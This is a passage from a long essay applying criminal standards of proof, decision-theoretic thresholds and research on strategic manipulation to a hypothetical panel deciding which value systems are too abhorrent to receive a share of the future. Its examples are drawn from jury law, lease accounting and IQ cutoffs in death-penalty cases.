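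Lee's later article, *Reasonable Doubt and Disagreement* (2018), puts figures on the effect of disagreement. It uses the "equal-weight view", on which people equally well placed to judge a question should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. Suppose eleven jurors are 90% sure of guilt and the twelfth puts it at 20%. The average is (11 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 12, or about 84%, so if the standard is 85%, all twelve should vote to acquit. Lee thinks jurors should reason like this about facts but not about moral questions, because juries exist partly to express and enforce the community's morality. Levenbook (2018), in *Does Belief Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Require Unanimity Among Jurors?*, notes that Lee ends by suggesting that moral issues perhaps need not meet the criminal standard at all.

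If panellists' probabilities are averaged with equal weight, a single dissenter would often block exclusion under a 90% standard. Suppose eleven of twelve panellists are 95% sure that a value system is too abhorrent and one is 20% sure. The average is just under 89%, so the panel must let the value system in. With the other eleven at 95%, any dissenter below 35% would have the same effect. Dissent of that size would be common, because panellists from different traditions would disagree about many of the moral claims.

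Under Lee's reading of the criminal standard, a value system would receive a share whenever reasonable people disagreed about whether it was abhorrent. Some would welcome this, since exclusion is permanent, but such disagreement is weak evidence of whether a value system deserves protection. In 1800 many respected people defended slavery, so a panel of that time would have had to admit a group that planned to fill its galaxies with slaves. If Yudkowsky is right that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, the same panel would have found little reasonable disagreement about excluding people who accepted it. In the "selfish bastards" example, 90% of people endorse the offending world, and the panel could exclude it only by calling nearly everyone unreasonable.

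Lee's objection applies more to the verbal standard than to a numerical one. Under "beyond a reasonable doubt", panellists must judge whether a doubt is reasonable, and it is hard to call a doubt unreasonable when thoughtful colleagues share it. Under a 90% rule, each panellist states how confident she is. She can be 95% sure that slavery is abhorrent while knowing that intelligent people once disagreed, if she thinks she has understood something they missed. The rule would have to specify whether panellists should move towards their colleagues' figures. Lee would have them do so for the forecast but not for the moral claim.

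### Scoring depravity

Another approach is to replace the moral question with a list of factual ones. This is useful in American sentencing law, because many states allow a harsher sentence for a crime that was "heinous, atrocious, or cruel". *The Depravity Standard I* (Welner, O'Malley and colleagues, 2018) reviews these statutes and the appeal cases that interpret them. Three of its four authors work at the Forensic Panel, a New York practice whose experts assess criminal cases.

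Welner and colleagues found that definitions of a heinous murder vary from state to state and that many are vague. Florida's statute names the factor without explaining it. Arkansas calls a murder especially depraved if the killer relishes it, or shows indifference to the victim's suffering and takes pleasure in the killing. Tennessee requires torture or physical abuse beyond what was needed to cause death, whereas Kansas does not require the victim to have suffered consciously. In South Dakota, any murder of a child under thirteen counts as vile. The same killing could therefore be heinous in one state and not in another. They also complain that the statutes focus on what the offender did and largely ignore intent and attitude. They argue that this leaves jurors, who have seen few other crimes, to decide by impression and makes them open to bias.

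The proposed remedy is the Depravity Standard, a set of items that jurors, judges or parole officials can score against the evidence. The items cover the offender's intent, actions, choice of victim and attitude before, during and after the crime. Real felony cases serve as points of comparison, and the public helps decide which features make a crime depraved. Its designers want the standard to work for assaults and frauds as well as murders, and to be able to show that a crime was not depraved.

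A list like this makes a standard of proof much easier to apply. Whether an offender chose a victim because the victim was helpless is a question of fact, and a juror can be 90% sure of it. Whoever selects the items still makes a moral judgement, but makes it once, in advance and for everybody, much as a legislature does when it lists the victim's youth as an aggravating factor. A panel on value systems could likewise agree on its items before it knew which groups would apply for a share. The items might include whether a movement wants others to suffer as an end in itself, and whether the people in its territory could leave.

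However, a score from such a list is not a probability. A movement with 18 points out of 25 is not 72% likely to deserve exclusion, and someone would still have to decide how many points are too many. Public input makes the list more legitimate, but it records what people currently find abhorrent, and they may be wrong. Lee's view of the jury also suggests that jurors who only tick items no longer express the community's morality in the case before them. Items written for human crimes might also miss what is wrong with a value system that nobody has yet imagined, which is when a panel would need the most help.

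### Why the estimates are hard to check

A weather forecaster who says "90%" can find out whether it rained. Over many such forecasts, it should rain about nine times in ten, and if it doesn't, the forecaster can adjust. Criminal courts get some feedback of this kind when new evidence clears a person they convicted, but judges of value systems would get much less.

An excluded value system never receives its galaxy, so nobody sees what its holders would have done there. If a value system that gets a share does something terrible, its neighbours might find out. The panel would therefore learn of some of its wrongful inclusions and almost none of its wrongful exclusions. If it corrected only the errors it could see, it would become steadily harsher, with little evidence that it was excluding too many value systems.

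Even complete feedback would come from too few cases to show whether a panel's probabilities were accurate. Suppose a panel gave a probability of 90% in twenty cases and later learned the truth about all of them. If that figure were accurate, the panel would be right eighteen times on average. A panel that was right only 80% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of being right at least eighteen times.

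Attaching a probability to the moral claim is harder still, because no later event could show that the claim was false. Later generations might regret an exclusion, but they could be mistaken. They would also be descendants of the groups that the panel let in, and nobody from the excluded group would have any power to argue its case.

Some partial checks are possible. Panellists could practise on historical movements by reading anonymised accounts of what was known before each one gained power, then forecasting what it went on to do. This would test their forecasts against real outcomes, although a galaxy offers opportunities that no past movement had. For the moral claim, the organisers could give the panel the same file again a year later, without the earlier answers, and count how many verdicts changed. Frequent changes would show that figures of 90% were too high. Consistent answers would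 prove much less, because panellists could make the same moral mistake both times.

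## Where a number would come from, and why courts refuse to state one

Decision theory offers a way to work out a number for an exclusion standard from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. The law professor John Kaplan applied it to trials in 1968, and according to Pi and colleagues, most scholars who favour a numerical standard of proof have followed his approach. The people who write an exclusion standard could instead pick 90%, which is about the average of judges' answers in surveys, but that would only copy a habit of criminal courts.

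### From two costs to one threshold

Let E be the harm of wrongful exclusion, meaning how much worse the future would be if the panel excluded a value system that deserved a share than if it included it. Let I be the harm of wrongful inclusion, meaning how much worse the future would be if the panel included a value system that deserved exclusion than if it excluded it. Let p be the probability that the value system deserves exclusion.

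1. If the panel excludes the value system, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × E.
2. If the panel includes it, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × I.
3. Excluding therefore has the lower expected cost when p × I is greater than (1 − p) × E.
4. Rearranged, this means that the panel should exclude when p is greater than E / (E + I).

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give Kaplan's condition as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is equivalent to the formula using E and I. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so it stays the same if a larger share of the future doubles both E and I.

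Writers have proposed different ratios. The best known comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

| How bad a wrongful exclusion or conviction is, compared with the opposite mistake | Threshold | Who has used the ratio |
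|---|---|---|
| 20 times as bad | 95% | John Fortescue, 15th-century judge |
| 10 times as bad | 91% | Blackstone |
| 5 times as bad | 83% | Matthew Hale, and John Adams at the Boston Massacre trial in 1770 |
| Equally bad | 50% | Ordinary civil cases |
| One hundredth as bad | 1% | Nobody, in criminal law |

The last row matters for value systems. In Yudkowsky's example, where hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, wrongly excluding a group that would have made a heaven loses 1 point, and wrongly including a group that makes a hell loses 100. The threshold for exclusion is then a 1/101 chance that the group makes a hell, or just under 1%.

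A panel that applied a 1% threshold honestly would exclude almost everybody. Few people could be 99% sure that their own values, given a galaxy and unlimited time, would never lead to something monstrous, and the panellists would have the same doubt about theirs. A better response is to make wrongful inclusion less harmful. If inspectors could enforce a ban on torture reliably enough to reduce I from 100 times E to a tenth of E, the threshold would rise from 1% to 91%. The drafters therefore can't settle on a number until they know what other protections will exist. The fanatics in Cederborg's example, who openly want everyone else to suffer, would be excluded at any threshold in the table.

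Legal writers have disagreed about how to measure the two costs. Some score each mistake and count a correct verdict as zero. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, objects that value has no natural zero point, so nobody can say that one outcome is ten times as bad as another, just as nobody can say that one day is twice as hot as another in Fahrenheit. Differences between outcomes can be compared, which is why E and I are differences here. Pi and colleagues reach the same short formula by arguing that the cost of a false conviction is the lost benefit of a correct acquittal, so including both would count the same thing twice.

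The formula fails if the judge would rather convict even an innocent defendant, a possibility Kaplan noticed. This would be odd in a criminal court, but it could be common in a division of the future. If the other groups split an excluded group's territory, a panellist from one of them might gain from a wrongful exclusion. The drafters would have to count the excluded group's losses too, rather than leave each panellist to work out E privately.

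### What a stated number gives away

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. A judge with a threshold of 95% treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror with a threshold of 60% treats it as one and a half times as bad, and someone who insists on 100% treats it as infinitely worse. People who apply a verbal standard also weigh the two errors, but nobody else can see the weights, and they may not be aware of them either.

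*Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* (Connolly, 1987) describes how jurors who say directly how certain they need to be before convicting give very different figures from those implied by the values they assign to the four possible results of a trial. Connolly attributes this gap to people's uncertainty about which mistake is worse, not to the methods of asking.

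Two delegates could therefore agree to exclude only value systems that are abhorrent "beyond a reasonable doubt", even if one thinks wrongful exclusion is 1.5 times as bad as wrongful inclusion and the other thinks it is 19 times as bad. If they had to write their thresholds as numbers, 60% and 95%, they would discover the disagreement.

Courts have mostly avoided stating a number. American judges often quote Blackstone's ratio but have refused defence lawyers' requests to put it to the jury, as Indiana's highest court did in 1887. In a 1978 case about jury size, the US Supreme Court called a ten-to-one ratio of costs "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption", but it has never adopted a ratio.

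If someone has to decide how much harm each kind of error does, it matters whether they decide once for all cases or separately in each one. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a standard of proof must be "calibrated in advance", because the parties need to know who bears the risk of error. The philosopher Larry Laudan would make an exception for people with several serious prior convictions. He thinks wrongly acquitting them does more harm, so he would convict them at about a 70% probability of guilt.

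Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, answers that the criminal record would then count against the defendant twice, by raising the jury's estimate and by lowering the threshold. If the record alone made jurors 80% sure of guilt, under a 70% standard they would convict even if the rest of the evidence pointed mildly towards innocence. Police would also have a reason to look among former convicts whenever a crime went unsolved. A panel that set a lower threshold for movements with a violent history would make the same mistake, since the history should already have raised its estimate.

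### Why 91% does not mean ten to one

DeKay showed that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent. A 91% threshold therefore doesn't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. With that threshold the ratio can take any value, and wrongful convictions can outnumber wrongful acquittals.

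For example, suppose a panel with a 91% rule judges 1,000 value systems, and its estimates are accurate, so that 95% of the systems it rates at 95% deserve exclusion.

| The panel's estimates | Wrongful exclusions | Wrongful inclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 value systems at 95%, 100 at 5% | 45 | 5 |
| 100 value systems at 95%, 900 at 50% | 5 | 450 |

In the first row, there are nine wrongful exclusions for every wrongful inclusion, the reverse of what Blackstone wanted. In the second, there are 90 wrongful inclusions for every wrongful exclusion. The panel was equally careful both times, and only the cases differed. Hamer's *Probabilistic standards of proof, their complements and the errors* makes the same point about courts, where you can't calculate how many errors a standard will produce without assuming how certain the evidence tends to be.

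In both rows, 5% of the panel's exclusions are mistaken, although its rule tolerates a 9% risk. The 9% applies only to a value system that barely reaches the threshold, and most of the excluded systems are further above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that with a 90% threshold, courts should expect at most 10% of their convictions to be mistaken. It adds that a 50% threshold produces the fewest mistakes in total, whatever the mix of cases. Choosing 91% therefore means accepting more mistakes overall in order to have fewer wrongful exclusions, the worse kind.

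All of these figures assume accurate estimates. The law professor Erik Lillquist invented a group of 100 defendants for whom a 90% threshold would acquit 68 guilty people and convict one innocent one. Pi and colleagues object that his jurors judge implausibly badly, since four of the seven defendants they rate as 5% likely to be guilty are guilty. They accept that real jurors could make the same kind of error to a lesser degree, and suggest correcting for any consistent bias. If jurors told to convict at 80% convict at 72%, the judge can tell them to use roughly 89%.

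A panel on value systems could rarely use this correction because it would get so little feedback on its verdicts, but it could measure its own inconsistency. Koppl describes a British study in which researchers seated "shadow juries" to hear the same trials as the real ones. The two juries disagreed in seven of 28 usable cases. One of them must have been wrong each time, so the average error rate was at least 12.5%. Two panels that judged the same value systems separately would give a similar minimum error rate, but the true rate could be higher because both panels could agree on a wrong answer.

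DeKay concludes that the probability threshold is sound but the wish for a particular ratio of mistakes is not. Laudan (2012), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, also considers Blackstone's ratio a poor tool for setting the standard. Blackstone's sentence can be read as a wish about how many mistakes of each kind occur or as a judgement about how bad each kind is. Pi and colleagues prefer the second reading because people can argue about it with evidence, whereas the first has little to support it beyond Blackstone's preference for the number ten.

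### Announcing a rate of error

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, made the best-known case against a numerical standard of proof in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He knew that courts convict some innocent people, but he thought that telling jurors to accept a stated chance of doing so was different because it puts the defendant's rights in "deliberate jeopardy". On his view, a society affirms the dignity of the accused by insisting on "the greatest certainty that seems reasonably attainable", and an instruction to convict at 95% would abandon that insistence.

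Pi and colleagues reply that judges adopted "reasonable doubt" to replace an older rule under which any doubt meant acquittal, so the standard has accepted some risk of error from the start. They also doubt that many defendants would mind the indignity of a stated figure if it improved their chances of acquittal.

There is some evidence that it would. According to McCauliff, Tribe also predicted that jurors who hear of an acceptable risk will apply a weaker standard than they should. In Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment, however, 43% of mock jurors found the claim proved under a legal definition of reasonable doubt, and only 31% did under the 91% figure. A 91% rule would probably make conviction more likely among people who start out stricter, such as the many in England who think that any doubt requires an acquittal, because it is looser than the standard they already apply.

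Tribe's point about dignity partly carries over to value systems, because the people who hold them have dignity even though the systems do not. With a numerical standard, these people would learn that the panel had accepted up to a 9% chance of being permanently wrong about them. They might well resent this and fight the decision, as Yudkowsky feared people would if a project favoured somebody else's values. A verbal standard would keep the figure from them without reducing the risk. A new panel would also not have much symbolism to protect, since the words of the criminal standard get their authority from centuries of use in court.

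Tribe also worried that jurors impressed by formulas and decimal points would see their role as "largely mechanical and automatic". The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article replies that jurors who understand numbers would not be intimidated by them, which is a reason to teach jurors about probability. A panel would have time for that, but its members would still be tempted to hide behind the figure, because it is easier to say that the estimate came to 92% than to defend excluding someone.

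Tribe's third worry was that a juror can reach a probability of guilt only by starting with some probability before hearing the evidence, which he thought would undermine the presumption of innocence. Pi and colleagues answer that jurors start with some probability whether or not anyone mentions it, and that a judge could express the presumption as a low starting figure.

This objection is more serious for value systems. Koppl calculates how strong the evidence must be to make a juror 90% confident of guilt from different starting points. A juror who starts at 10% needs evidence that is 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. One who starts at 50% needs evidence nine times as likely, and one who starts at 90% needs none. Jurors are told to presume innocence, however loosely they follow the instruction, but there is no agreed presumption about strangers who want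 a galaxy. Two panellists could therefore accept the same 90% rule and the same evidence and still reach opposite verdicts. A numerical rule would also need to state the starting probability.

### The defence of leaving it vague

Some courts object to explaining the standard in either words or numbers. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, held in 1988 that jurors "know what is reasonable" and that definitions only "muddy the water". In *United States v. Hall*, decided the same year, the defendants complained that the trial judge had defined reasonable doubt improperly. Judge Kanne wrote the opinion for a panel that included Richard Posner, a judge and scholar who had treated trials as one instrument for maximising social welfare. Kaplan's formula reflects the same outlook, but the court still does not let jurors hear a definition, let alone a number, and it confirmed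 the ban in 2023.

Buisman (2024), in *Definite Convictions*, criticises the ban because psychologists increasingly find that the undefined phrase fails to protect defendants from uncertain convictions. In Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's experiment, for example, jurors given no definition required less certainty to convict than those told to be "firmly convinced". The ban makes even less sense for value systems, because jurors may already have heard of reasonable doubt, whereas nobody has an everyday understanding of how sure one should be before denying people a galaxy because of their values.

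Judge Jerome Frank defended vague jury instructions in a 1954 civil case, *Larson v. Jo Ann Cab Corp.* The trial judge had spoken of a "degree of conviction" without explaining that he meant belief and not a criminal conviction, and the confused jury came back to ask whether it should apply "beyond the shadow of a doubt". Frank upheld the instruction anyway. He doubted that any wording would work better, and he suggested that people would miss the "resources of ambiguity" if someone did find perfectly clear language. McCauliff comments that an instruction written to preserve ambiguity is more useful to appeal courts than to the jurors who have to follow it.

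Lillquist argues that the ambiguity is useful because it leaves jurors free to find the best threshold for each case, which varies with the costs of the two mistakes. If jurors were doing this, those who heard the same case should settle on similar thresholds, but Pi and colleagues point out that their thresholds differ widely. Pi and colleagues add that if the law wants jurors to choose a threshold, the judge could tell them so. Lillquist considered such an instruction and rejected it because the lawyers would then argue about the threshold.

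A panel with a few enormous cases has less need for this flexibility, since it could decide beforehand how bad each type of error would be. Vague wording does help diplomatically, because rivals who would never agree on 60% or 95% might all sign a treaty that excludes value systems "clearly" too abhorrent to include. But this would only postpone the argument until the first case, when each would know which group stood to lose.

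Most judges have simply disliked the idea of a number. The judges Simon surveyed almost unanimously rejected it, though hundreds of them gave a figure when she asked. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that probable cause, the standard for an arrest, is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Judge Farrell's remark about fool's gold in *In re As.H.* reflects the same dislike. Judges know a great deal about trials, but their dislike is weak evidence about how jurors respond to a number, because no court has tried giving jurors one.

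### The case for a number

In *United States v. Copeland* (2005), Judge Weinstein, who had polled his colleagues for *Fatico*, thought a court is justified in putting a number on a legal standard even though the choice is "somewhat arbitrary". Many useful legal rules are arbitrary in the same way. A voting age of 18, for example, is better than letting each polling station decide who seems mature.

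Saunders's argument from equal protection, that defendants should not depend on how their particular jury reads a phrase, rests partly on a survey. According to Seltzer and colleagues, he gave 130 college-educated business professionals some training in probability and then asked what reasonable doubt meant to them. Their answers ran from 50% to 99.9%. The training evidently did not produce agreement, which supports his claim that the vagueness lies in the words and not just in people's grasp of percentages. His remedy, a shared numerical threshold, would remove one of the two reasons identical cases end differently, but jurors could still estimate the probability of guilt differently.

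Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in a 1979 case that the effect of standards of proof on decisions may be unknowable, but that the standards still express the value society places on individual liberty. Pi and colleagues put more weight on what instructions do. They think it would be indefensible to keep an instruction for what it expresses if experiments show that another protects people better. They rely heavily on Kagehiro and Stanton here, and go too far when they claim that verbal standards by their nature have no measurable effect. Hartsough and colleagues later found a clear difference between the effects of the criminal and civil standards, both stated in words.

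Equal treatment is the strongest reason to use a numerical standard when dividing up the future, because the parties would be rivals and would suspect the judges of favouring the judges' own groups. A group that lost its share at an estimate of 92% could at least check that another group with the same estimate had also lost its share.

### A number without the word "probability"

Jon Newman, a federal appeals judge, wants to give jurors a number that expresses a degree of certainty, not a probability. In *Taking "Beyond a Reasonable Doubt" Seriously* (2019), he finds it "astonishing" that appeal courts tell trial judges not to explain the standard. He would tell jurors that they need a very high degree of certainty, at least 95 on a scale from 0 to 100. He doubts that today's appeal courts would approve the instruction, and says he is writing for the future.

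Newman avoids "probability" because it usually means the chance that something will happen, and the crime either happened or didn't. He also expects jurors to understand the word in different ways. Neither reason is very strong. People often speak of the probability of a past event, such as the butler having done it, to mean how confident they are that it happened. A certainty scale can be just as ambiguous, since the witness in *As.H.* described a "seven or eight" as very certain.

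His distinction is useful for value systems in a way he did not intend. The forecast of what a group would do with its share concerns the future, so "probability" suits it even on his definition. The claim that this conduct would be bad enough for exclusion is not an event, but some panellists who refuse to give it a probability might be willing to say how certain they are. The cost formula works only if a certainty of 95 can be treated as a probability of 95%. If a panellist's 95 merely means "very sure", we cannot infer from it how often she will be wrong.

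### New Zealand's attempt in words

According to the legal blog post *Checking the foundations* (2006), three judges of New Zealand's Court of Appeal wrote a model direction in *R v Wanhalla* (2006) that tells jurors to convict only if they are "sure". It is not enough that the defendant is probably or even "very likely guilty", but the prosecution does not have to prove guilt with absolute certainty, which is virtually impossible when reconstructing past events. The three also advised trial judges not to use percentages.

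Justice Susan Glazebrook was less certain about that advice. She had found in research on juries that jurors often seem to accept 75% certainty, and sometimes 50%, and she worried that they were too reluctant to treat a doubt as reasonable. She thought it arguable that the law should require 100%, since the reasonable doubt standard is closer to 100% than to 75%. Justice Grant Hammond opposed expressing the direction mathematically because the prosecution does not have to prove absolute certainty. His reason counts against a figure of 100%, but not against 95%.

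The direction is still in use. A trial judge quoted in the New Zealand Supreme Court's *2024 NZSC 80* (2024) told jurors that it contained the best definition of reasonable doubt he could give them. Australia's High Court took a different position in 2017, preferring that judges not explain the phrase but allowing them to contrast it with the lower civil standard, according to *We may agree on what something is, even if we disagree* (2017).

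The New Zealand wording comes close to setting a number. Someone who is 91% sure of guilt would normally call it very likely, so she would have to acquit, and the threshold must lie above Blackstone's. But people disagree about "very likely" too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for probabilities above 90%, but Seltzer and colleagues report that 556 people asked what it meant in the panel's statements put it between 65% and 75%. A juror who reads it that way might think 80% is more than very likely, and convict.

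### Whose costs

A criminal court can tolerate Weinstein's arbitrariness because the plausible figures are close together. The ratios of Hale, Blackstone and Fortescue range from 5:1 to 20:1, which give thresholds between 83% and 95%. The plausible figures for excluding a value system range from about 1% to well over 90%, depending on how bad the worst futures are and whether anyone could stop them.

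The people choosing the figure would also disagree about what counts as a harm. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering will set I very high and want a threshold near zero. Someone who thinks every way of life adds something irreplaceable, or who expects to be in the minority, will set E high and want a threshold near 100%. Because their values are what is in dispute, no neutral calculation can settle the ratio. They would have to bargain over it before anyone had accused a particular group, because once a group's share was at stake, every party could work out which number would produce the verdict it wanted.

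## How each kind of standard can be manipulated

If the parties agree on a number in advance, they cannot move the threshold once they know whose share is at stake, but they can still try to influence the estimate that the panel compares with it. Under a verbal standard, they can try to influence both, because each judge's threshold is private and can shift without anybody noticing.

Claimants with abhorrent aims would hide them. Rivals who expected to divide up a group's share if it were excluded would try to make the group look worse than it is. Some judges would favour a result before seeing the evidence, out of loyalty, fear or disgust, and look for a respectable way to reach it. Judges could also be rivals, since they would probably come from groups with claims of their own.

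### Stopping just short of a published number

Computer scientists study this problem as "strategic classification". Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant may then change what the Jury sees, which takes some effort or money. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant as he was before the change. Their example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

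In the model, a Contestant gets −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, so one who would be rejected will change his features to be accepted if that costs less than 2. A Jury that knows the costs can predict who will do this and move the cut-off to compensate. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the right cut-off is 50, and a Jury that expects Contestants to push their scores up judges every case correctly by publishing 52 instead.

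Suppose the exclusion standard is 90%, and concealing evidence can lower the panel's estimate by five points. A group that the full evidence would put at 92% is then estimated at 87% and receives a share. The same is true of every concealing group from 90% up to just below 95%. If the panel lowers its threshold to 85%, it excludes these groups, but it also excludes honest groups between 85% and 90%.

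| Estimate on the full evidence | What the claimant does | Estimate the panel reaches | Under a 90% rule | Under an 85% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | Discloses everything | 87% | Included | Excluded, wrongly |
| 87% | Conceals | 82% | Included | Included |
| 92% | Discloses everything | 92% | Excluded | Excluded |
| 92% | Conceals | 87% | Included, wrongly | Excluded |
| 97% | Conceals | 92% | Excluded | Excluded |

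"Wrongly" here means contrary to what a 90% rule would decide with the full evidence. If every group concealed evidence, the 85% rule would make no mistakes. It harms only honest groups, so it would give even groups with little to hide a reason to conceal evidence.

Which threshold is better depends on what proportion of groups conceal. If the 90% came from the formula E / (E + I), the expected loss from deciding a case the wrong way is (E + I) multiplied by the gap between the true estimate and 90%. Excluding a group at 87% is therefore as bad, on average, as admitting one at 93%. If groups' true estimates are spread evenly between 85% and 95%, the 85% rule is better only when more than half of those groups conceal. The drafters would have to guess that proportion, because successful concealment leaves no record.

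Some groups would also be better at manipulating their estimates than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models candidates from two groups, one of which can raise its scores more easily, as richer families can by paying for test preparation. A wealthy movement with lawyers and publicists might lower its estimate by ten points, while a small tribe might not know how to lower its own at all. Under the 85% rule, the movement could then receive a share even if the full evidence put it at 94%, while the tribe could receive nothing at 86%.

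Keeping the number secret would not help much. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models contestants who have to estimate an unpublished rule from such information. Contestants could learn little from a panel with only a few cases, but the parties who negotiated the number would already know it. Secrecy would also prevent an excluded group from checking whether the panel treated others the same way, which is the main attraction of using a number.

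A better defence is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message but loses money by removing the link to malware, because the message exists to deliver the link. Their classifier, which took into account how hard each feature is to change, beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. Similarly, a movement can easily rewrite its manifesto, but if it recruits by promising its followers power over other people, it can't drop the promise without losing followers. It also can't easily change how it has treated its members for thirty years.

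A spammer has only some revenue at stake, but a claimant who stands to gain a galaxy would do nearly anything to look harmless, and would have to keep up the act only until the division was final. The model therefore implies that evidence that is merely hard to fake is not enough when the prize is that large. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best rule is also computationally intractable in general, but that would matter little with a few dozen claimants. A panel's main difficulty would be that it does not know how hard concealment is for each of them.

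### Leases written to 89%

American companies spent four decades responding to a published threshold with large sums at stake. A company that leases a building or an aircraft owes years of payments, much as if it had borrowed the money to buy it. Under an accounting standard issued in 1976, it had to show the lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt if the lease met any one of four tests:

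1. The company would own the property by the end of the lease.
2. The company had an option to buy the property at a bargain price.
3. The lease lasted at least 75% of the property's expected economic life.
4. The payments, discounted to their present value, came to at least 90% of the property's fair value.

If the lease met none of them, it counted as a rental and stayed off the balance sheet.

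In a 2005 report to Congress, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) observed that a lease committing a company to payments of 89% of an asset's value differs little economically from one committing it to 90%, yet the accounting is completely different. Companies had therefore written leases that came close to the lines without crossing them. Lawyers, banks, accountants and insurers helped, and the staff wrote that lease structuring had become "an industry unto itself" over thirty years.

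The staff examined the filings of 200 companies and estimated that all American public companies together had committed about $1.25 trillion in future payments under leases that were not on their balance sheets, compared with about $45 billion under leases that were. These totals don't show how much of the off-balance-sheet amount companies had arranged in order to get around the tests, since there are ordinary reasons to rent, or how many leases stopped at 89%. Better evidence that companies reacted to the standard comes from a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas, which Hunter, Rose and colleagues cite in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*. After the standard appeared, companies that had relied heavily on the kind of lease it would put on the balance sheet cut back on those leases and took on more of the kind that stayed off it.

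Companies already had to disclose their lease payments in the notes to their accounts. In *Hidden Leverage in Nonfinancial Corporations*, a Federal Reserve paper, Kallen (2026) estimates that about 29% of listed companies made substantial use of these leases, and argues that many did so to appear less indebted to investors who do not read the notes. When a new standard put the leases on balance sheets from 2019, the affected companies cut their capital spending by 25% and their research spending by 14%, which would be surprising if everyone had already taken the leases into account. Kallen also cites a 2019 study by Caskey and Ozel, who found no evidence that companies used the leases to make their accounts look better, so the motive is still in dispute.

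According to Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*, the board that writes American accounting rules decided that nearly all leases should appear on the balance sheet, except those of twelve months or less. This ended the practice without the board having to choose a better percentage, but it created a new threshold at twelve months. Kallen reports that, by one estimate, companies moved from long-term to short-term leases after the board announced the change.

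The SEC's staff blamed the "all-or-nothing" treatment as well as the percentages. An exclusion standard has the same feature, since a group at 89% gets a galaxy and a group at 90% gets nothing. If a group's share instead shrank steadily, from a full share at an estimate of 80% to none at 100%, concealing five points' worth of evidence would gain the group a quarter of a share, rather than the whole share it could gain under a 90% rule. But every group between 80% and 100% could then gain by concealing evidence, whereas under the 90% rule only those just above the line could.

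### When rivals push the score up

A rival instead wants to raise a group's estimate. Suppose rivals can add five points by paying hostile experts or tracking down embittered former members. A group that honest evidence would put at 87% then appears to be at 92%, and the panel excludes it. The panel could protect such groups by raising its threshold to 95%, but it would then also admit groups that honest evidence puts at 92%.

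If concealment lowers one group's estimate from 92% to 87% and rivals raise another's from 87% to 92%, the panel sees the more dangerous group as the safer one. Moving the threshold can fix one of these errors but not both. Rivals would target groups with large shares and few allies.

This already happens with IQ scores in US death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, but left the states to define intellectual disability. Alabama's definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties in everyday functioning, and the onset of both before age 18. A low score can save a defendant's life, so defendants gain from scoring low and prosecutors gain from showing that the defendant's true IQ is higher.

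Sanger's *IQ, Intelligence Testing, Ethnic Adjustments and Atkins* describes how some prosecution experts have raised the IQ scores of minority defendants through "ethnic adjustments". These experts argue that the tests understate the ability of people from certain groups, so it would be improper not to adjust the scores. Death Penalty Focus, in *Robert M. Sanger*, puts the adjustments at five to fifteen points and describes the case of Ramiro Hernandez, who had killed his employer in Texas and whose scores were in the 50s and low 60s. An expert raised one of them to 70 by scaling it to "Mexican norms", and a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the state could rely on this. Texas executed Hernandez in April 2014.

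Defendants can try to score low on IQ tests, and courts have worried about this. A Texas court decided that a defendant's true IQ was probably in the upper part of the range around his score of 74, partly because he faced execution if he scored too high. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), holding that a court may not use such personal factors to narrow the test's margin of error.

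### Arguing about what counts as the score

Even when a standard is a fixed number, people can still disagree about how to measure the thing it applies to. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the defendant had seven valid IQ scores, all between 71 and 80. Florida refused to hear any other evidence of disability unless he produced a score of 70 or below. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional because the state had treated an imprecise measurement as final. It wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number". If a person scores 72 on a test with a standard error of three points, their IQ is probably between 69 and 75. When that range includes 70, a court must consider other evidence too.

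That ruling dealt with the error in a single score but did not settle what to do with several. Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. The lawyers and judges had many ways to turn these five scores into one verdict, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) records.

| Way of reading Smith's five scores | Result | At or below 70? |
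|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
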